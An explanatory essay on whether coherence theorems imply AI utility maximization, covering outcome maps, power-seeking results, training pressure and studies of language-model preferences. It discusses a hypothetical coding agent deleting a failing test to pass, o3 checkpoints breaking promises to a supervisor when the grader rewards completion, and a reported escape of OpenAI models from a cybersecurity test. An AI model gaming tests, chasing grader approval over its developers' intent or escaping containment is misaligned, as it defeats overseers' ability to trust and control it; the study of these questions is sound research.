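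The restriction to results constrains utility only if an outcome map groups different transcripts into the same outcome, or if the final state is something outside the text, such as whether a test passes or a file exists.

### One coding agent, two kinds of final state

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files. Suppose a user asks one to deal with a test that fails because a function adds tax twice. The agent first opens the function's file, the test file or the README. It then repairs the function, deletes the test or stops without changing anything. Opening a file doesn't change the repository (the project's files).

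This agent opens the function first and repairs it. If it had opened the test first, it would have deleted the test, and if it had opened the README first, it would have stopped.

There are nine possible transcripts. A utility function can assign 2 to the one the agent produces, 1 to each of the two it would have produced after a different start, and 0 to the other six. This utility depends only on the final transcript, and it makes the agent's choice strictly best at every point.

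If the final state is just the repository, there are only three outcomes: repair, deletion and no change. After opening the function, the agent could have reached any of them and chose repair, so repair is at least as good as the other two. By the same reasoning, deletion is at least as good as the others because the agent chose it after opening the test, and so is no change because the agent chose it after opening the README. All three outcomes must therefore have equal utility, so only a constant utility function fits the agent's behaviour.

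The result would be more informative if the agent also repaired the function after reading the README. We could then assign a utility of 1 to repair, 1 to deletion and 0 to no change. These utilities describe an agent that prefers removing the failure to leaving it, and is indifferent between fixing the bug and deleting the test that caught it.

Each of the three openings has three possible endings, so there are 27 patterns of behaviour. The table shows how many of them a utility function can explain.

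| The final state is | Some non-constant utility fits | Some utility strictly prefers the result reached to the other results available |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 27 | 27 |
| The repository | 21 | 3 |

The six patterns that allow only a constant utility over repositories are those in which each opening leads to a different ending. In each of the three that pass the stricter test, every opening leads to the same ending.

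Real repositories often keep a record of every change, so a final state that includes this record also includes part of the path. A comment on the toy theorem imagines someone who cares what a historical ledger will contain in 2050. That person could do anything for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody can alter the ledger, caring about its contents is a way of caring about the path. Similarly, a coding agent that wants a clean log at the end has a reason to tamper with the log if the log isn't secure. If the log is secure, the agent's utility effectively ranks paths.

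### What a snapshot leaves out

In 2018, Shah raised two objections to restricting utility to snapshots (the state of the world at a single moment). A utility function over snapshots can't express everything people care about, and there is no reason to assume that an AI system will have one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide a reason, since it takes the outcomes as given.

Ngo's essay gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No single moment shows whether the author succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. Another example, which Shah suggested to Ngo, is a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. Playing the last note with a false memory of having played the rest would not satisfy this musician. Ngo thinks that people who follow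 moral rules, as almost everyone does some of the time, are also better described as caring about trajectories.

The coding agent's employer may also care how the agent does the work. Suppose the agent reads customers' private messages while looking for the bug. The final repository is the same as if the agent hadn't read them, so any utility that depends only on the final repository is the same too.

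Wentworth replies to such doubts that if a system makes and carries out long-term plans for some distant part of the world, it must behave roughly as if it maximizes a utility function over that part. This seems right for a system that cares about nothing else. But a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and to always act with honour. Bob makes long-term plans, but he may turn down the quickest way to pay off the debt if doing so would be dishonourable, so he would seem inconsistent to someone who looked only at his finances. Whether training produces agents that care only about distant results is a separate question.

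### Can observed behaviour be incoherent at all?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern all of an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences between options it will never face. An observer sees only a few choices, spread over time. Ngo tries two ways of extending coherence to such choices.

If outcomes are complete trajectories of the world, no sequence of choices is incoherent, for the same reason as with transcripts. If outcomes are snapshots, each has the same value whenever it occurs, and a coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value. The round trip through Berkeley is then incoherent if the traveller could have stayed put.

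But the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because by the end of the trip they are a little older and have new memories. Strictly speaking, each leg of the journey was a choice between new outcomes, so even the snapshot definition never rules out anyone's behaviour.

People ignore such details in everyday life. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although only the second ice cream comes with the memory of having refused one. No coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore this difference. Ngo concludes that the claim depends on grouping outcomes by the features humans consider important, and that the mathematical arguments for coherence then no longer support it. Ngo prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective.

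Ngo later added a note withdrawing confidence in the two definitions but standing by the essay's general argument. In reworking the argument, Ngo also found two more gaps in the snapshot definition. A constant utility function fits any behaviour under this definition too, so it has to rule out agents that are indifferent to too much. And if the agent can't see the whole state, some strange set of starting beliefs will always justify everything it was observed to do.

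One reply to Ngo is to treat two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish them. Nobody cares about the exact pattern in which a robot twitches, so a robot that twitches in one particular pattern would no longer count as a utility maximizer. This gives the claim content, but Ngo answers that the claim then depends on empirical facts about which goals to expect, and that arguing for those facts through coherence doesn't help much.

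### How the ranked outcomes affect power-seeking

Much of the worry about utility maximizers is that they would stay switched on and gather power, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has shown that this tendency also depends on what the utility function ranks.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent sees a black-and-white image of four pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the image. If it flips pixel 2, it keeps control. For any utility function, we can shuffle its values among the outcomes in every possible way. The more outcomes an option leaves open, the more of these shuffled functions have their best outcome there.

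| What utility ranks | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Shuffled utilities that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and images | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | As many as favour dying |
| Images only | 1 | $4^{49}$ | All but about one in $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8 in 9 |

A dead agent can still take actions, though they have no effect, and a utility over actions and images distinguishes between those actions, so in the first row dying leaves as many outcomes open as surviving. Turner counts 16 final images for a surviving agent, which would make the last figure 16 in 17. But each flip switches the number of black pixels between odd and even, so only 8 of the 16 images are possible after exactly 50 flips.

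These results assume a finite number of outcomes and an agent that acts optimally. The final-state case also assumes that the agent sees the full state, stays in its last state forever and maximizes average reward. The fractions count utility functions and don't measure how likely anyone is to build an agent with one of them. Turner has since called the work "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treats reward functions as goals and trained policies as optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumptions of optimality and full observability and study decision procedures from optimal to random to learned. Many of these are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing a setting can redirect them from one kind of outcome to another. Turner and Tadepalli connect this property to power-seeking.

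A chat transcript contains the model's own tokens, so it belongs in the first row of the table. Maximizing utility therefore gives no general reason to seek power when utility is defined over transcripts, the domain on which every deterministic chat model maximizes some utility function. The end token is an exception because it leaves only one possible transcript, while any other token leaves many, so most shuffled utilities favour continuing the chat. This tendency involves no power over anything outside the chat.

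Adding a log of the agent's actions to the final state also moves an agent from the last row to the first. The log doesn't change what the agent can do to the image. The tendency to survive returns if we consider only utility functions that ignore the log.

### Coherence as a matter of degree

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* replaces the yes-or-no test with a comparison of two ways to generate a policy. The first draws a reward function at random and then picks a policy that is optimal for it. The second draws the policy itself at random. The more likely the first method is to produce a given policy, relative to the second method, the more coherent that policy is.

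In small deterministic environments, the policies that score well on this measure tend to keep their options open. A follow-up from April 2024, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, which Ngo mentored, trained classifiers to recognize coherence in simple reinforcement learning tasks. The classifiers also gave the expected answers for new policies that the researchers intuitively considered coherent or incoherent.

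For the coding agent, if we draw a random utility for each of the three repository states, the pattern "always repair" is optimal whenever repair gets the highest utility, which happens one time in three. Picking one of the 27 patterns at random produces it one time in 27, so it is nine times as likely when we draw utilities. A pattern whose result depends on which file the agent opened first has probability zero when we draw utilities, because random utilities almost never tie. But if we draw a random utility for each of the nine transcripts instead, all 27 patterns have a probability of one in 27 under both methods. The measure then gives the same value to an agent that always repairs the function and one that deletes the test whenever it happens to open the test first.

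## Do training and the threat of exploitation supply the missing restriction?

A utility function over results can rule out behaviour, but the theorems discussed so far give no reason to expect that a chat model has one. The usual reason comes from Yudkowsky, who argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent with circular preferences wastes time and money, like the traveller who pays for a round trip through San Jose and Berkeley. A capable agent would stop wasting them, and its choices would then fit consistent preferences.

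Shah's 2018 post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, describes how people extend this argument to advanced AI. If we could spot an exploitable mistake in the choices of an agent much smarter than us, the agent could spot it too, and would correct it if that was worth the trouble. So the agent will look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many people think that expected utility maximizers are dangerous, so the argument seems to show that intelligence alone would make an AI dangerous.

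### Whose resources go to waste?

Suppose a coding agent has time to fix only one of two equally serious bugs. The bug in the billing file would take 40 minutes to fix, and the one in the report file would take 10. The agent fixes the billing bug because its file comes first alphabetically. Anyone who values fixed bugs and spare time would call this a dominated strategy, since fixing the other bug instead would save half an hour.

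But suppose the agent cares only about working through files in alphabetical order. Then it got what it wanted, and the lost 30 minutes didn't matter to it. Its preferences over histories are complete and transitive, so it maximizes a utility function even though it wastes time.

The argument from waste therefore has the hidden premise that the agent cares about the resources it loses or about something they could buy. This premise is especially doubtful for a chat model. If a customer talks the online shop's model into paying the same refund twice, the shop loses the money. The loss doesn't change the model, which will make the same mistake tomorrow unless someone retrains or replaces it.

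An agent that nobody can exploit may still lack a utility function over money. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker concedes that the agent must also never pass up free money. A model that refuses every request can't be exploited, but it does pass up free money. The speaker still expects an AI system to take free valuables if it is powerful enough to end the period of acute risk from AI. That is plausible for a system with plans that money would help, but the alphabetical agent has no use for money.

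### What the theorems leave open

Shah objects that one can't infer goals from intelligence and the theorems alone. An agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" could be intelligent, in the sense that part of it predicts the world accurately while its actions ignore the predictions. Shah agrees that no one would build such an agent, but he points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI systems.

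In a later comment he argues that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a deterministic world that it can predict perfectly. An agent in that world never faces a lottery, so most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms place no constraint on it, and the theorem implies little more than that its preferences are transitive. It would be very surprising if transitivity were enough to show that an AI system will take over the world.

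Shah prefers to think of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to choose between, but a transitive agent's choices reduce to one ranking of ten items. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, yet ten utilities determine every choice among them. The theorem allows these utilities to take any values.

Those values also determine how much harm a small error does. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. Maximizing this slightly wrong function would not be a catastrophe. Shah thinks the familiar worry about slightly wrong utility functions concerns errors about broad concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

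### Kosoy: a model for agents that already have goals

In a review of Shah's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepts its main point but doubts that Yudkowsky was making the argument it attacks. Kosoy reads him as claiming that any goal-directed agent must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. Goal-directed agents matter because they are the main source of danger and because we may need powerful ones to defend us against the rest.

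The alphabetical agent is not a counterexample to this conditional claim. If we decide that the agent isn't goal-directed, the claim doesn't apply to it. If we decide that alphabetical order is its goal, expected utility describes it correctly, but the agent shows none of the behaviour that worries people. Kosoy agrees that the claim is vacuous without further constraints and concludes that researchers should look for better assumptions than those of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

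The two also disagree about which systems have goals. Shah cites Google Maps as a system that plans without seeking resources, even though a person who follows its plans gets where they want to go. Kosoy replies that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent agent builds its own model and would discover that resources are useful. That discovery doesn't determine whether the agent would seek resources, because an agent can know that money buys computing time and still care only about the order of its files.

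### Grace: inconsistency as a pressure

Grace objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication when it should be about probability. In her view, coherence matters if it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out. Her argument concerns preferences an agent actually has inside it, not preferences an observer attributes to it from its behaviour. An agent whose internal preferences conflict has a reason to change them, and Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average.

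Suppose an agent really does prefer the refund to the replacement, the replacement to the voucher, and the voucher to the refund. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle, and each reversal gives a different favourite remedy. So the pressure moves the agent toward a ranking but doesn't determine which one. The agent can also avoid reversing any preference by treating a refund instead of a replacement as different from a refund instead of a voucher, and keep choosing as before.

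That repair would be unattractive to an agent that wants money for customers, since the agent would still give some of them less than they could have had. An agent that doesn't want this has no reason to object to it. The alphabetical agent is under no pressure, because its preferences never conflicted. Grace's argument therefore works for agents that already care about results to some extent, and its force depends on how many AI systems start out that way.

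Richard Ngo raised a related difficulty in the comments on Grace's post. He thinks the argument still relies on observers defining utility from behaviour, and that a definition that fits every agent can't explain what becoming more coherent would mean. Grace's appeal to inner preferences is a reasonable response, but it requires a way to find those preferences in a real system, especially one whose stated preferences may be just more text.

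### Thornley: avoiding losses without a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem proves that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. The most important exception is an agent with incomplete preferences, which can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility.

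Suppose an agent prefers a £20 refund to a £19 refund but has no preference between a replacement mug and either refund. This lack of preference is not indifference, because an agent indifferent between the mug and the £19 refund would prefer the £20 refund to the mug. No utility function represents the agent's preferences, since the mug would need the same utility as both refunds, which have different utilities. The agent also looks exploitable, because it might swap the £20 refund for the mug and then the mug for the £19 refund, ending up a pound worse off.

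Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up £20, it keeps the mug when someone offers it £19. It avoids the loss without forming a preference between mugs and money.

This rule makes the agent's choices depend on the past. If it had received the mug as a gift, it might accept £19 for it. Someone who records only the items on offer sees the agent refuse a swap on one occasion and accept the same swap on another. However, a utility function over complete histories, such as transcripts, fits this behaviour as easily as any other. Thornley's agent is therefore a counterexample only for a utility function over refunds and mugs.

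A commenter on the post called its title perverse, arguing that one could equally say there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. That is a fair objection to the title. But just as anyone relying on Arrow's theorem has to check that its assumptions hold for the voting system in question, anyone predicting that AI systems will maximize utility has to show that they will have complete preferences over something other than histories.

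The converse also fails, because maximizing expected utility protects an agent only from losses by its own standard. The alphabetical agent has complete preferences and maximizes expected utility, but it would still give up its whole budget for permission to open the next file in order.

### Yudkowsky's argument from training

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the second half of 2026, when he commented on Shah's post that it misses how the argument works. Almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that run in circles, and natural selection also works against such strategies in animals. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but he argues that training would eliminate it.

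Yudkowsky adds that this is why an attack on the company Hugging Face succeeded. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked the company. Yudkowsky thinks models with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack.

One reply splits the argument into two parts, the first to show that outcomes are what matter to the agent, and the second to show that a highly competent agent of this kind will seek power and resources. Its author accepts training as a good reason for the first part, particularly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's answer or code is right, and even expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and the author thinks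 the remaining gap matters for alignment.

Part of the dispute that followed is about what counts as a "coherence argument". One participant objects that the term has always covered a wide family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument from training. The other side answers that a forecast of how developers will train their models is a different kind of claim from a result about agents that already steer toward outcomes. The choice of usage matters little, because the forecast needs evidence about training either way.

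The participants also discuss a play stock market in a school. The students don't care about ending up with fake money, but they love making share prices show funny numbers, so nobody takes the market's many easy profits. A defender of Yudkowsky replies that these students would soon run out of money and leave the market to consistent traders. That is right if traders need money to keep influencing prices, but not if the teacher tops up every account each morning. A chat model is closer to the second case. Its developer decides whether it stays in use, so any pressure toward coherence has to come through the developer's choices and the training process.

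### Which preferences does grading remove?

A simplified model of training shows how far Yudkowsky's argument reaches. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability $\pi(h)$ of every history by $e^{\eta r(h)}$, where $r(h)$ is its grade and $\eta$ is the size of the step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For any two histories,

$$\frac{\pi'(h_1)}{\pi'(h_2)} = \frac{\pi(h_1)}{\pi(h_2)}\, e^{\eta\,[r(h_1) - r(h_2)]}$$

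Suppose a coding agent gets one point if the tests pass at the end. In half of its successful runs, it reads the README once before the repair, and in the other half it reads it twice. Both kinds of run earn one point, so their ratio stays at 1 to 1 however long training lasts. If the second reading lowers the score by 0.01 points and $\eta = 1$, the ratio of two-reading runs to one-reading runs falls to about 1 to 148 after 500 rounds.

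Grading therefore removes preferences over histories when they lower the grade. The alphabetical agent won't last if it keeps running out of time, and neither will an agent that trades in circles if the grader counts its money. Yudkowsky is right about overwhelming preferences, because in some environment they will make the agent lose reward. But grading by results alone doesn't change preferences among equally good routes, so a mild preference that only breaks ties can survive.

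A useless habit can even spread. For small steps, the share of histories that have some trait $s$ changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)$ per round, which is positive when histories with the trait tend to get higher grades. Suppose half of all runs read the README twice. These runs succeed 90% of the time and the others 70%, but only because the runs that read it twice also happen to check their work. The covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, so double reading becomes more common although it contributes nothing.

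*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. One experiment trains a policy simple enough to store as a table. Reward depends on a hidden quality of each action. The experiment keeps the reward function fixed and varies how common a trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with that quality. Traits that correlate positively with reward become more common, and those that correlate negatively become less common.

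Selection can also produce resource-gathering in a system that has no preference for resources. A commenter on Shah's post imagines a chess program that searches so many moves that the computer runs out of memory. The operating system shuts down other programs to free memory, which lets the chess program search further and win more often. Training would reinforce the wide search, even though the chess program has no information about other programs. This hypothetical case shows why resource-gathering alone doesn't reveal an agent's preferences.

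Reinforcement learning usually also assumes that a goal can be written as a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* examines when this is possible, starting from preferences over histories and adding a new axiom. Roughly, adding the same step before two possible futures may change how much better one is than the other, but not which is better. A preference for consistent spelling violates this, because "grey" is better than "gray" after "colour" and worse after "color". The axiom therefore restricts preferences over histories, but if the description of every step includes the whole conversation so far, no two histories share a future and the restriction disappears.

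### Evidence from o3

In practice, a grader bases its score on text it reads or checks it runs and does not see the results themselves, so training might teach a model to aim for a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

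Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking while the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model seeking reward then behaves the same way as one trying to do what the developers want. The researchers therefore train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents that present claims about the grader as fact. In one set, the grader might reward completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other these are swapped. Both copies then do the same task. Putting the claims in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize that it is being tested.

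They applied this method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
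| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from roughly 300 trials. The researchers also tested harmless coding style preferences, using documents that claimed, for example, that users prefer for-loops while the grader prefers a more compact notation. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

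These results bear on preference domains because the experiment was designed to change a model's beliefs without changing its preferences. Under the repaired indicator utilities, beliefs never affect the choice of the next token, so two copies with the same fixed utility would break the promise equally often. The same is true if both copies cared only about finishing the job and keeping their word, because the documents don't change which action finishes the job and which keeps the promise. A fixed preference for the grader's approval explains why the copies differ. We could still write a separate indicator utility for each copy, with the random draws included, but neither would have predicted the other copy's behaviour.

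The grader's approval is a much coarser outcome than a transcript, since it treats all histories with the same score as one outcome. It can also differ from the result in the world. If the grader looks only at the final files, a reward-seeking agent's preferences depend on results as the grader sees them. If the grader reads the whole transcript, those preferences also depend on the path. Training can thus supply an outcome map, but the map depends on the grader and may not be the one the developer intended.

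The method doesn't isolate beliefs perfectly. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The measure also doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but simply try to please the user in an ordinary chat.

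### More varied training

Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on following the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning continues, because this general strategy scores well in many environments. Developers may therefore not be able to remove the remaining quirks by training on a wider range of tasks.

Training on varied tasks should favour general strategies. In 1,000 practice runs on a single task, a trick that helps only with that task has 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the runs are split equally among ten tasks, the trick has 100 chances, while a strategy that works on all ten still has 1,000. Variety also makes it more likely that an arbitrary preference over histories will lead to losses on some task, which supports Yudkowsky's argument.

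However, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards are both general strategies, and they earn the same reward wherever the grader is right. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a broader range of tasks alone would remove reward-seeking. If every grader only checks that no test fails, a coding agent that deletes failing tests will score as well as one that repairs the code, however many repositories it trains on.

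## What do chat models' choices between described outcomes show?

A grader supplies one outcome map, but researchers can also write their own by describing outcomes in words. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a chat model two descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They ask which state of the world it would prefer and tell it to answer with only "A" or "B". Any series of letters the model might produce fits some utility over transcripts. The experiment is a nontrivial test because it counts every reply that selects the parrot as the same outcome.

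The parrot's place in the model's ranking therefore has to stay the same when the parrot is option B instead of option A, when the labels are numbers instead of letters, when the question is worded differently, and when the other option is a bicycle instead of a holiday. These requirements are called *invariance restrictions*, and a model's choices can violate any of them.

### How often random choices pass

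Suppose a researcher asks about every pair of $n$ outcomes and the model always has a strict preference. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs with two possible answers each. A transitive pattern of answers is a ranking, and $n$ outcomes have $n!$ rankings, so the transitive share of all patterns is

$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}$$

The restriction is much tighter if the researcher asks each question twice, with the options swapped, and requires the model to choose the same outcome both times.

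| Outcomes | Pairs | Transitive share, each pair asked once | Transitive share, each pair asked in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 0.011% |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million | about 3 in $10^{21}$ |

Economists use such shares to judge how much a test can show. Stephen Bronars proposed simulating people who choose at random and counting how many fail, which measures the test's *power*. Reinhard Selten's index is the share of observed subjects who pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. If 90% of models ranked three outcomes transitively, the index would be 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. With five outcomes and the same 90%, it would be 0.78. For the claim that a deterministic model maximizes some utility over transcripts, the index is always 0, because every model and every random chooser passes.

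When a model samples its answers, the restriction has to be stated in terms of probabilities. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) requires that there be a single ranking such that, for each pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked outcome with at least a minimum probability, set at either 0.5 or 0.9. With three outcomes, if we draw the three choice probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, 75% of draws fit some ranking at the 0.5 minimum, but only $6 \times 0.1^3 = 0.6\%$ do at the 0.9 minimum.

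Random choice is a weak baseline, though. A model that always prefers the outcome with the longer description never produces a cycle, and only rewording the descriptions would reveal what it is doing. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly notes that passing its audit would show that a utility function can represent the choices for the items, questions and prompts tested, but would show nothing about new ones.

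### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The set contains 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select those likely to be most informative. For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, presented each pair in both orders and combined the counts.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a random utility model in which the shocks follow a normal distribution. If outcomes $x$ and $y$ have average utilities $m_x$ and $m_y$ and variances $v_x$ and $v_y$, the model chooses $x$ with probability

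$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = v_x + v_y$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks $x$ about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more the model behaves as if it had one noisy ranking.

The fit improved with the models' general ability, as measured by a standard knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Their choices are still not perfectly transitive. Five hundred outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 0.5% would mean more than 100,000 cycles.

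A second test compared the fitted utility of lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with their expected utility. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over individual candidates.

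Mazeika and colleagues checked several of the invariance restrictions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, changed the labels, and placed the question after long extracts from software projects. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on the prompt, although with hundreds of outcomes the correlation can be high even if many close comparisons reverse.

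### Picking "A" every time

The effect of option order was harder to deal with. When a model had no clear favourite, it often picked the same letter regardless of which outcome that letter labelled. In these cases GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns these choices into a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference in the fitted model.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the habit reflects indifference, because a model that has to pick a letter and has no preference needs some default answer. As evidence, they show that utilities fitted to the averaged data predict held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

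But averaging over the two orders also hides violations of position invariance. A model that always answers "A" violates it on every pair, yet after averaging it looks indifferent among all 500 outcomes, and a constant utility function fits it perfectly. The better predictions show that there is a ranking in addition to the position habit. The model may still have a preference on pairs where the habit determines its answer, because a strong habit could override a weak preference.

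*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) retested the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* by adding a "No preference" option. Mazeika and colleagues had fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of people from each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The later paper asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the model chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, an unequal ranking of countries reappeared.

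If both scales measured one fixed ranking, the second should have shown no pattern. GPT-4o may have weak tendencies that appear only when it can't stay neutral, or it may have learned in training that "No preference" is the proper answer to questions about the value of lives. Either way, its forced choices don't predict its answer when it can stay neutral. The critics averaged ratings and did not recompute the exchange rates, so their experiment challenges how the rates were interpreted more than how they were calculated.

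Neutral answers are common in other tests too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked about their preferences. Between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. "Depends" may be a sensible reply to a question that leaves out important details. It may also reflect incomplete preferences, which forced choices hide.

### Improving an outcome step by step

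Another criticism is that, even if forcing a choice is acceptable, a model's choices may be inconsistent when an outcome gets slightly better. Suppose a model prefers a library that opens only on Saturdays to a new bus route, and prefers a library that opens all weekend to the Saturday library. It should then prefer the weekend library to the bus route. If it picks the bus route instead, its preferences form a cycle.

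Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test from such comparisons. They started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After human review and automated checks, they kept 100 "ladders" of seven versions. Each model then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with each option shown first in half the trials. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven versions over one statement. A curve passes if it never falls as the outcome improves.

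Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of curves passed on average. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 without chat training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so ambiguous ladders can't explain the failures.

Larger models did not do consistently better, contrary to the trend in *Utility Engineering*. Reasoning helped more, at least in the GPT-5.4 family.

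| Model | Curves that pass without reasoning | Curves that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere fails the whole curve. If the six steps in a curve were independent, an error rate of about 8% per step would be enough to produce the average pass rate. But a flat curve passes, so a model that ignores the improvements can score well, and the average curves for Opus 4.6 were notably flat.

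Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which each step up the ladder raises the odds of choosing that outcome. Given one held-out trial in which the language model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the fitted model gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the order of the versions was shuffled. Choices can therefore be predictable even when reversals are frequent.

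This helps explain why the same kind of question can produce both very few cycles and many failed curves. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in utility, so moderate errors don't change their order. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close together, so the same errors can reverse them. A single utility function may therefore describe a model's strong preferences well and its weak ones badly.

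### One noisy ranking or several rankings?

Cycles in sampled choices don't by themselves rule out a single ranking, since noise can produce them. But if the noise has the same distribution for every option and is independent between them, it limits the possible choice rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time, because the utility gap between A and C is larger than either of the other gaps. The general condition, that A's win rate over C is at least the higher of the other two rates, is called *strong stochastic transitivity*.

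Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items on each of four topics: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, the choices departed from a single ranking by more than the noise could produce. The departures remained significant when the researchers looked only at answers to one wording of the question, with the options in one order.

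The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* is more flexible, because it gives each outcome its own variance. An outcome with a high average utility but a very high variance can lose surprisingly often to one with a low average, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. But the outcome with the higher average still wins more than half the time, so the model can't produce a cycle in which each outcome beats the next more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B produced such a cycle when choosing whom to sacrifice. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

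Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose the online shop's model begins each chat with one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability:

- refund, replacement, voucher
- replacement, voucher, refund
- voucher, refund, replacement

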